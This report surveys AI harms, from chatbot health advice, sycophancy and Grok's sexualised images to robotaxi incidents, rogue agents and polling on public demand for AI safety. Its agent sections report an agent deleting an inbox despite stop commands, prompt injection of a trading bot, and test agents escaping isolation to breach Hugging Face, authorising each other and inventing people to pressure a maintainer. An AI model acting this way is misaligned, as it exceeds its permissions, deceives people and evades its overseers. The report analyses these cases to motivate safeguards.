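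Real injuries are harder to trace to a chatbot, because doctors rarely see the conversation. A 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine* describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and spent three weeks there with bromide poisoning. His doctors could not read the conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it suggested bromide and gave no specific health warning.

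A single accuracy score is a poor requirement for a product that advises on symptoms. A chatbot could avoid underrating any emergency by sending everyone to hospital, or be right about most headaches by telling everyone to rest. The developer needs separate limits on how often the product underrates emergencies and how often it overrates harmless cases, and should measure both rates with ordinary people typing the questions.

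### Chatbots and vulnerable users

In the health studies, a single wrong answer could do harm, but for users in a mental crisis the danger can build up over weeks of replies that each seem friendly. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting habit of flattery and agreement sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too agreeable. The company said that adding a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that previously limited sycophancy.

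Long conversations make sycophancy worse. A language model produces each reply from the conversation so far. Suppose a man writes that his colleagues are spying on him, and the first reply treats this as plausible. Both messages become part of the input for the next reply. After a hundred such exchanges, most of the model's input supports the delusion. A friend might get worried or tired of the subject, but the chatbot remains available at any hour. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones.

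OpenAI made this statement on the day that Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in a California court. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. His parents allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him harmful information and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. In its answer to the court in November 2025, OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's protections.

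The two accounts partly agree. A system can recommend a helpline 100 times and still continue a conversation it should have ended or passed to a person. But neither the parents' complaint nor the company's answer is a court finding, and both sides chose which messages to quote.

The case against Character.AI, a service on which users talk with invented characters, went further but also ended without a finding on the facts. Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that presented itself as a romantic partner, and that the company had designed the service to have this effect. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim. The company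 and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

Atherton's list of additions to the AI Incident Database for the summer of 2026 includes a report that Character.AI chatbots exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content, and an allegation that GPT-4o reinforced a California man's delusions before he attempted suicide.

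It is difficult to estimate how often chatbots contribute to such outcomes. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million people who used it each week at the time. Many people in distress turn to the chatbot, but the figure does not show whether it made them worse. Some may have had nobody else to talk to, and the replies may have helped them. Researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use a chatbot to separate harm from help, and a lawsuit about one death cannot provide that comparison.

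Whatever the answer to that question, these cases suggest that a chatbot should respond to signs of suicidal thinking or delusion as safely at the two-hundredth message as at the first. Developers can test this only with whole conversations, including ones in which the user keeps returning to the same belief.

### Sexual images without consent

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. In late December 2025, many users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to remove the women's clothes or put them in bikinis. Grok's account posted the edited pictures publicly, often under the woman's own post. Users needed no special software or skill, and the woman and her followers could see the result within moments. Atherton describes this as producing sexualised content on demand on a highly visible platform.

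The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. The *New York Times* counted 4.4 million images in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The estimates differ partly because the Center included men and children and used a broader definition of "sexualised".

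Neither figure is a count of victims, because the researchers saw the finished images but not the requests and could not tell how many began as a photograph of a real person who had not agreed. The estimate for children is scaled up from only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about 20% too high or too low. If only one sexualised image in a hundred showed a real person without her consent, that would still be tens of thousands of images in less than two weeks.

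On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation in replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not protect the people shown in them. Five days later X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothes for any user, including subscribers, and that X would block such images in countries where they are illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it the person had not consented.

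A requirement to refuse only when consent is missing is hard to put into practice because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed. A simpler requirement is that the system never turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image. The developer would have to check this everywhere people can use the model, including the separate app and the replies on X. The requirement would not stop developers who sell this ability. For example, one of the database's entries reports that at a school in Zacatecas, Mexico, someone made and sold AI-generated sexual images of at least 400 minors.

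### Wrong identification and scoring

Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a large collection of photographs. The software turns each face into a list of numbers and returns the photographs whose numbers are closest to the suspect's. Some photographs will always be closest, even if the suspect is not in the collection. If the collection holds 10 million photographs and the software wrongly accepts one comparison in a million, a search will return photographs of about ten innocent people on average, all of whom will look a lot like the suspect.

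A false facial recognition match can also mislead a witness. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's security camera with his old driving licence photograph. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video. She picked Williams, but her choice added little independent evidence because the software had already selected him for his resemblance to the man in the video. Police held him for about 30 hours, and the prosecutor later dropped the case. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition result or a line-up that followed directly from one.

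Other police forces have made similar arrests. Entries that Atherton listed in 2026 describe the reportedly wrongful arrests of Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman, and of Kimberlee Williams in Maryland. In both cases, police allegedly relied on a false match.

Some groups face a higher risk than others. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the software that police use to search their national database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Requirements for such software should limit false matches for each group separately, because an average over all searches would hide this difference of more than 100 times. Police should also be required to have evidence from outside the software that connects a person with the crime before they make an arrest.

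Software also scores people who apply for jobs. In January 2026, two applicants sued Eightfold, a company whose software helps employers sort applications. They allege that Eightfold collected information about applicants and scored each of them from 0 to 5 on how well they were likely to do in the job, without telling them or letting them correct mistakes. They argue that such a score is a consumer report, like a credit report, so applicants have a legal right to see and dispute it. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses information that applicants share or employers provide.

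The applicants don't have to prove that their scores were wrong, which would be hard without seeing them. But if the allegation is correct, nobody outside the companies could have noticed a wrong score. The requirement that follows is that applicants are told software has scored them, can see the information behind the score, and can ask a person to correct it.

### How the causes compare

These harms have four main causes: model errors, product design, misuse by users, and people or organisations relying on outputs without checking them. Most of the cases involve more than one.

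| Case | Model error | Product design | Misuse | Failure to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Farris* briefs | False quotations and a misdescribed ruling | The draft mixed real and false quotations | None | The lawyer |
| ChatGPT Health study | Underrated emergencies | Advice went straight to the public | None | No professional stood between advice and patient |
| Raine lawsuit | Harmful replies, as alleged | Weaker safeguards in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged | OpenAI's defence, which the parents reject | Flagged messages did not end the conversations, as alleged |
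| Grok images | Little, since users got what they asked for | Anyone could request edits in public replies | Central | X acted only after the images had spread |
| Arrest of Robert Williams | A false match | The search returned lookalikes | None | The police |
| Eightfold lawsuit | Not established | Secret scores, as alleged | None alleged | Applicants had no chance to check, as alleged |

A more accurate model would have helped most in the first two cases and in the arrest, but it would have made Grok's images more convincing. Whether something counts as misuse also depends on what a developer could have expected. Suicidal teenagers will use a popular chatbot even if its terms of use forbid it, so a developer has to plan for them. It was also predictable that people would ask an image editor on a social network to undress women.

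Companies often rely on a human check as the last safeguard. It failed in the *Farris* briefs, at two firms in the insurance case, and at Sullivan & Cromwell, which had a second review. The failure rate of such a check should be measured, just as it would be for software. Suppose a tool gets 1 citation in 20 wrong and a careful lawyer misses 1 error in 10. Each citation in the final document then has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one error in a brief with 30 citations is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%.

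## What goes wrong when AI systems act on their own?

A lawyer who misses 1 AI error in 10 still catches the other 9 before a judge reads them. When an AI system acts on its own, nobody gets that chance. By the time anyone sees that a robotaxi has entered a closed lane or that an agent has deleted an email, the mistake has taken effect, and a person can only prevent the next one. The number of wrong actions that a malfunctioning system completes before it stops is roughly:

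*n* = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Here *r* is the number of wrong actions per second, *t*₁ is the time until someone notices, and *t*₂ is the time that person needs to stop the system. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second. If its owner notices after 20 seconds and needs another 70 to reach her computer, she loses 180 emails. A human assistant who deletes one every 10 seconds would have deleted nine in that time.

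The damage also depends on whether she can undo it. Email services often keep deleted messages for a few weeks, so she may get all 180 back. But nobody can reverse a collision, or make the wrong people forget a confidential document they have read.

Actions also affect people who never chose to use the system. The customer who asked about her heater could have checked the manual instead, and a few bad answers would have taught her to be wary. A road worker behind a line of cones can't choose whether a robotaxi drives past him, and its passenger's willingness to accept the risk doesn't make him any safer.

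### Robotaxis outside their planned conditions

A driverless car's operational design domain is a list of the roads, speeds and weather it can handle safely. The car must detect when it has left those conditions and then do something safe. In several situations in 2026, cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, failed to detect the change or to respond safely.

Atherton lists an incident on 20 April 2026 in which a Waymo car reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and was swept into a waterway. Maps still show a flooded road as a road, and the water's surface gives little sign of its depth. A developer can exclude floods from the design domain, but this protects people only if the car detects the water in time to stop. Smoke poses the same problem. In June, a car from Zoox, another robotaxi company, reportedly entered a fire scene hidden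 by smoke, which led to a recall over how the company's cars detect heavy smoke.

A closed freeway is hard for a driverless car to recognize because the road surface may be in perfect condition, with only temporary cones, signs and parked trucks to show that driving there is not allowed. Waymo cars reportedly entered closed construction zones in Arizona and California in April 2026. More did so on 18 May, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, says restrictions and corrective actions followed. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to keep them out of such zones.

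The problem came back in November, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Another Waymo car appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back all the lanes behind them. The road ahead of the patrol cars is empty, and there may be no sign that forbids overtaking, so drivers have to infer the rule from how the police are driving.

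The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes the ban to those incidents. The ban stays until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*). It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

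Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company's own analysis also found fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Both statements can be true and the department can still be right about the hazard, because a low average crash rate over millions of miles, mostly on ordinary roads, is weak evidence of safety in the few hundred metres where people are working on foot.

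The problem's return after a recall is more worrying than any single incursion. Each closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles, so a correction that works on the closures engineers studied may fail on the next one. Engineers would need to test it on closures they had not used to develop it. Recalls have continued. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by 30 November Waymo had issued two on a single day, and one still had no fix.

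Three cars in one closure also illustrate a risk of shared software. Suppose a human driver has a 1 in 100 chance of misreading a closure. If three such drivers judge it independently, the chance that all three misread it is 1 in 1,000,000. Three cars with the same individual error rate but identical software may respond in nearly the same way, so the chance that all three misread it could be close to 1 in 100. Human drivers sometimes follow each other into a mistake, but a fleet can repeat one much more consistently.

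A driverless car that can't continue often stops where it is, which isn't always safe. On 1 March a Waymo car reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. In May another was reportedly stuck in place while vandals smashed it with a passenger inside. A requirement that the car "stop when in doubt" therefore also needs to cover where the car stops and how it gets moving again.

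### Software agents in ordinary use

A software agent is usually a language model inside a program that can carry out commands. The model produces text, the program turns some of that text into an action such as deleting a message, and the result goes back into the model's input for the next step. The owner's instructions, the agent's earlier steps and any emails or web pages it has opened are all in the same input. The model may therefore follow an instruction from a stranger, or fail to follow one from its owner.

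In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, although she had told it to check with her before acting. Atherton's entry states only that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete her emails, but adds that it continued despite commands to stop.

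On either account, the inbox's only protection was instructions given to the model that was deleting the emails. Instructions influence what a model produces but do not block anything. In a long task they can even disappear, because many agents summarise earlier text to make room for more, and the summary may leave them out. A mail program that required Yue to press a button before any deletion would have worked whatever the model produced. Her job also makes it hard to blame the incident on a user who knew too little about AI.

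In May 2026, Meta's support bot reportedly enabled strangers to take over well-known Instagram accounts. Computer scientists call this kind of failure a confused deputy, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. A support system can change the login details of accounts that the person asking doesn't own. Account recovery makes this especially difficult because the real owner often can't log in either. If the bot can make the change after a persuasive conversation, its permission is too broad. Separate software should require proof of ownership before the change is made.

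An agent can cause harm even without permission to change anything. In March 2026, an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees not authorized to see it. According to intelligibberish, the exposure lasted about two hours and included proprietary code, business strategies and user-related data. Meta confirmed the incident but said that no user data was mishandled, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. If an employee followed the advice, as the database's title suggests, the employee used permissions that the agent lacked. Restricting the agent would not have helped, but requiring a second person to approve any change to who can see sensitive data might have.

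AI agents can be manipulated by instructions placed in the material they process, a technique security researchers call prompt injection. In May an X user reportedly sent a Morse code message that led a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. That month, someone also reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to try to manipulate Galileu, an AI system. A filter may catch some of these instructions, but the trading bot would have lost much less if a person had needed to approve transfers above, for example, $100.

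Most of the evidence about these cases comes from press reports and one user's own posts, so the diagnoses are partly inference. Even so, in each case a restriction or approval step outside the model would plausibly have reduced the damage.

### Agents under test

Companies have published far more about agents that caused trouble before release. Developers test whether new models can break into computers, because criminals might use them to do this. Testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure its full ability. In 2026 several such tests affected organisations that had no part in them.

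The most serious incident began at OpenAI in July, when models in a test of hacking skills got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They entered parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model the company never intended to release. The models were mainly looking for answers to their test.

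Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on the platform. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI says that the July events did not affect its customers' data. In September, Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also used more than 10 websites for unauthorised communication earlier in the year, though this did not amount to hacking.

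Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the intrusion the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. One of its teams had seen earlier signs in late May, when agents left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was.

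OpenAI already monitored the reasoning that many of its models write out as they work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and has since connected the monitoring to automatic alerts, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked in July.

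The difficulty of the tasks seems to have contributed. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages to each other. Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. One agent questioned in its written reasoning whether it was allowed to act on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a message saying to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some other agents refused to take part.

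Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), disagrees with newspapers that called the agents "rogue". He says they had been given a task and cheated at it. Scientific American similarly argues that an agent with a broad enough goal and access to the real world can cause damage without an agenda of its own. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but only partly reassuring, because ordinary customers also give agents broad goals and access to real accounts.

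OpenAI responded by isolating its tests more strongly, tightening limits on internet access, and requiring monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It paused part of the training of its newest models. It is also training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and has written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, replaced the affected credentials, and improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

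A week after OpenAI's announcement, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, found a similar problem in a hacking challenge it had run 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

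AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so this was not an escape from isolation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The difference is a weak basis for ranking the two models. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort. Faulty instructions in some runs also made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, although agents misbehaved in runs without this fault too.

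AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each test. It is also introducing checks that each task can be solved in the intended way, and monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

A much smaller mistake can also lead an agent to a real target. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, made up a company name for a simulated attack and later found that it matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that models tried to get into the real domain in a handful of runs. The instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target and did not ask for anything outside the simulation, but the internet connection was on.

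Incidents continued after these disclosures. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, described three events from October in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Agents in an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, had probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, but they accessed no private data. Epoch AI calls the test an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so the risk may not be limited to tests of hacking skills.

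It is unclear how far these findings apply to released products. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers normally get, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This result supports the usual safeguards, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and some risk remains.

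### What agents need that chatbots do not

The appliance shop could let its chatbot issue refunds and send emails. The table lists five requirements for the shop, based on the lessons from these cases. The figures are illustrative, and a bank or a hospital would choose stricter ones.

| Requirement | A checkable version for the shop | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Least permission | The agent can refund only the order of the customer who has logged in, up to £50 | Meta's support bot |
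| Confirmation before irreversible acts | A member of staff approves any email to more than 10 customers and any deletion of records | Summer Yue's inbox |
| A working stop | The duty manager can halt every action within 10 seconds, whatever the model produces | Summer Yue's inbox |
| Logs | The software records each action, its time and the input behind it, where the agent cannot alter the record | The Hugging Face intrusion |
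| A named responsible operator | One named person on each shift can stop the agent and answers complaints from outsiders | The Hugging Face intrusion |

Least permission means giving a system only the access it needs for its task. This limits how bad the outcome can be, even when nobody can predict the mistake. OpenAI's test shows that a capable model may get around a limit its developers thought was secure, so developers need to test the limits as well as the model.

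Confirmation works only if the person approving can see the action itself. The volunteer in the AISI case could read the proposed code, so did not have to rely on the stories told by the agent's invented supporters. The approval must also come through a channel that only authorised people can use. Otherwise an agent may accept a message from another agent, as happened at OpenAI. Asking for approval too often is also a problem. If the shop's agent takes 200 actions a day and only two are irreversible, staff who must approve all 200 will probably start clicking without reading. The developer should decide in advance which types of action need approval, rather than leave this to the model.

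A stop mechanism has to work even if the model does not follow instructions, and a typed command may not. Fast detection can matter even more. In AISI's case, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, the alert came on 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. In the equation above, *t*₁ was up to about three days and *t*₂ at most an hour, so a faster stop button would have made little difference. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

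Logs help people find out what an agent did. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, when this would usually take days. The first commercial models it tried refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so the company used a model on its own computers instead. The people reading the logs must also recognise what matters, as the missed signs from May at OpenAI show.

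The last requirement gives outsiders someone to contact. Hugging Face had to defend itself and publish its first account before it knew whose agents were responsible. In Epoch AI's case, an affected organisation might have to deal with both a testing firm and the model's developer, and each might blame the other. The law may not settle who is responsible. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher interviewed in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, says the law on hacking by AI is unclear because the offence depends on someone knowingly breaking in. Even if nobody at a company intended the attack, naming an operator with the power to stop the agent would make clear who should have prevented it.

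## Do people demand more safety as they understand AI better?

Journalists have reported widely on the failures of chatbots, image generators, robotaxis and agents, and surveys leave little doubt that many people now want AI to be safer. The surveys give much weaker support to the common explanation that people want this because they understand AI better than before. According to that explanation, someone who has learned that a chatbot can invent a court decision, for example, will want a lawyer's software tested before anyone relies on it. If this is right, demand should rise as knowledge spreads, people who know more about AI should want more safety than people who know less, and teaching people about AI should make them more demanding.

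### How strong the demand is

Many of the recent surveys come from the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026 by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's institute NORC. Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

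People can think AI is developing too fast because they worry about jobs or electricity prices, so the question about pace is only indirect evidence of a demand for safety. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked more directly whether companies that develop AI should have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". In the poll, 86% of Americans said yes and 9% said no.

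The prospect of slower AI development may not have deterred many people from agreeing. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. For these people, a slower pace is an advantage. Naming a drawback usually makes a question a harder test, because people will agree to almost any benefit that seems to have none. A question that mentioned higher prices or less useful products might have produced a smaller majority.

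Neither poll shows whether demand has grown, which requires asking the same question more than once. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, has done this. Its *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less. A pollster's politics can influence which questions it asks and which results it emphasises, but 61% of Republicans also wanted more regulation.

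The importance people attach to AI has grown faster than their desire for rules. In December 2025, 7% of Navigator's respondents placed AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026, 21% did, though far more (61%) still chose the cost of living.

Figures from different pollsters are hard to compare because the wording of a question affects the answers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected people. Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so the overall direction does not depend on one pollster's phrasing. A change of a few points is informative only when the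 question and the method stay the same.

### Knowledge and opinion over time

The polling company Gallup and Bentley University regularly ask Americans about business and AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70% of adults call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults in May, and the previous round was nearly as large, so the eight-point rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

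These figures fit the common explanation, but the earlier ones do not. In 2023, 40% believed AI does more harm than good, so the rise in 2026 only returned the share to its 2023 level. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) shows trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved at first, from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. It then fell to 27%.

Meanwhile, Americans grew more familiar with AI. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that the share of adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025. It reached 44% in 2026, though Pew had changed the question by then. Opinion of AI improved during the first two years of this growth and worsened in the third, so familiarity alone can't explain the change in opinion.

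Fewer Americans think AI performs worse than people at driving (down seven points), financial advice (down six) and medical advice (down five) than in 2023. Yet about as many see more harm than good in AI as did then, so they don't seem to have turned against it because they discovered that it works badly. For developers, this means that a more accurate product will not necessarily reassure the public.

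Young adults are often cited as evidence that people who know AI well become wary of it. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, the share who see more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, according to Gallup. Adults under 50 are also about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT. But a group can contain both more users and more wary people without use making anyone wary. The following figures are invented:

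| Group | Users | Wary users | Non-users | Wary non-users | All wary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 younger adults | 60 | 24 (40%) | 40 | 28 (70%) | 52 |
| 100 older adults | 30 | 6 (20%) | 70 | 35 (50%) | 41 |

In this example, younger adults use AI more and are warier as a group than older adults, but within each age group, users are less wary than non-users. Real surveys show a similar gap between users and non-users. In Navigator's poll, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% were more anxious. Among people who rarely or never used it, 11% were more hopeful and 58% were more anxious.

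Frequent users of AI have a much better opinion of it but are only slightly less likely to want more regulation. In the same poll, 62% of them favoured more regulation, compared with 66% of all respondents.

### What people say they know and what they know

Most polls ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI, but these ratings partly measure confidence, which can grow because a chatbot is easy to use. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. About half of the respondents did not feel that they understood AI or when it was being used, but three in five said they could use it effectively. The researchers suggest that easy interfaces explain the gap.

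In that survey, people who reported more AI literacy trusted and accepted AI more, which doesn't fit the expectation that understanding AI leads to distrust. They also reported engaging with it more critically, so their trust wasn't simply naive.

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. They tested whether respondents could identify face recognition as a use of AI, Anthropic as an AI company, and deepfakes as a feared consequence of AI. About 23% got all three right. This group agreed more strongly than other respondents that AI requires regulation, by 0.26 points on a scale from 1 to 7, after adjustment for country, age, education, income, political views and several other differences.

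This is the best support for the common explanation, but the link is small. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk, so perceived risk mattered more than twice as much. Even if knowledge caused the whole 0.26-point difference, a modest spread of knowledge would barely move average opinion. The expected change is:

Δ*S* = Δ*k* × *b*

Here Δ*S* is the change in average support, Δ*k* is the change in the share of knowledgeable people, and *b* is the difference that knowledge makes. Gallup's increase from 64% to 70% gives Δ*k* = 0.06, so Δ*S* is 0.06 × 0.26, or about 0.016 points on a seven-point scale. This calculation treats Gallup's self-ratings as test results and leaves out further learning by people who were already knowledgeable. These problems would have to be severe to change the conclusion, because the estimated change is so small.

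Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations, whose features they varied at random. Respondents chose regulations meant to protect people's safety about 12 percentage points more often than those meant to promote innovation. This preference was similar among people with high and low knowledge scores. Knowledgeable people differed mainly in preferring that governments make the rules rather than technology companies, so they seem to have firmer opinions about who should regulate AI.

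### Who is most willing to use AI?

Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI are more willing to use it. Most people in four small surveys had predicted the opposite, and all 36 executives asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at knowledgeable customers.

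| Study | Participants | Measure of AI literacy | Measure of willingness to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | An index of AI jobs, skills and courses | National surveys about AI products |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | A test with 25 questions | Willingness to use a chatbot for four writing assignments |
| 3 | 401 online workers | A test with 17 questions | Reported use of five kinds of AI tools in the past six months |
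| 4 | 1,006 Americans in a representative sample | The 25-question test | Preference for AI over a person in five tasks |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | The 17-question test | Agreement with four statements about AI products |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | The 25-question test | Preference for AI over a person in 26 tasks |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | The 17-question test | Preference for AI over a person in ten tasks |

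In the first six studies, people with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI. Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. A person who doesn't know how a language model works may be amazed that it can write a love poem, while someone who knows that it continues patterns in text is less impressed. The last study tested this idea by randomly assigning people different types of task. People with lower AI literacy were again keener to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, but those with higher literacy were keener to use it for tasks such as checking a news outlet's sources.

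The strength of the link varied greatly. In a simple regression, the share of the differences between people that a factor explains is *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *df*), where *t* is the test statistic and *df* is roughly the number of participants. Literacy explained about 10% of the differences in willingness in the representative American sample, but only 0.5% in the fifth study. The general direction is well supported, but a person's test score would poorly predict how that person feels about AI.

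People with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI despite having more concerns about it. In the fifth study, they were more afraid of its effects on humanity and considered it less capable. In a follow-up to the sixth study, they also considered it less ethical to use AI for the tasks in question.

These results distinguish willingness to use AI, fear of it, and support for rules, which the common explanation tends to merge. People who scored higher on tests of AI knowledge were less willing to use AI in most of Tully and colleagues' studies, less afraid of it in the one study that measured fear, and slightly more supportive of regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey. If all of this holds in the same population, greater fear does not explain why more knowledgeable people are more supportive of rules. They may support them because they can picture specific failures and know that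 rules could prevent some of them.

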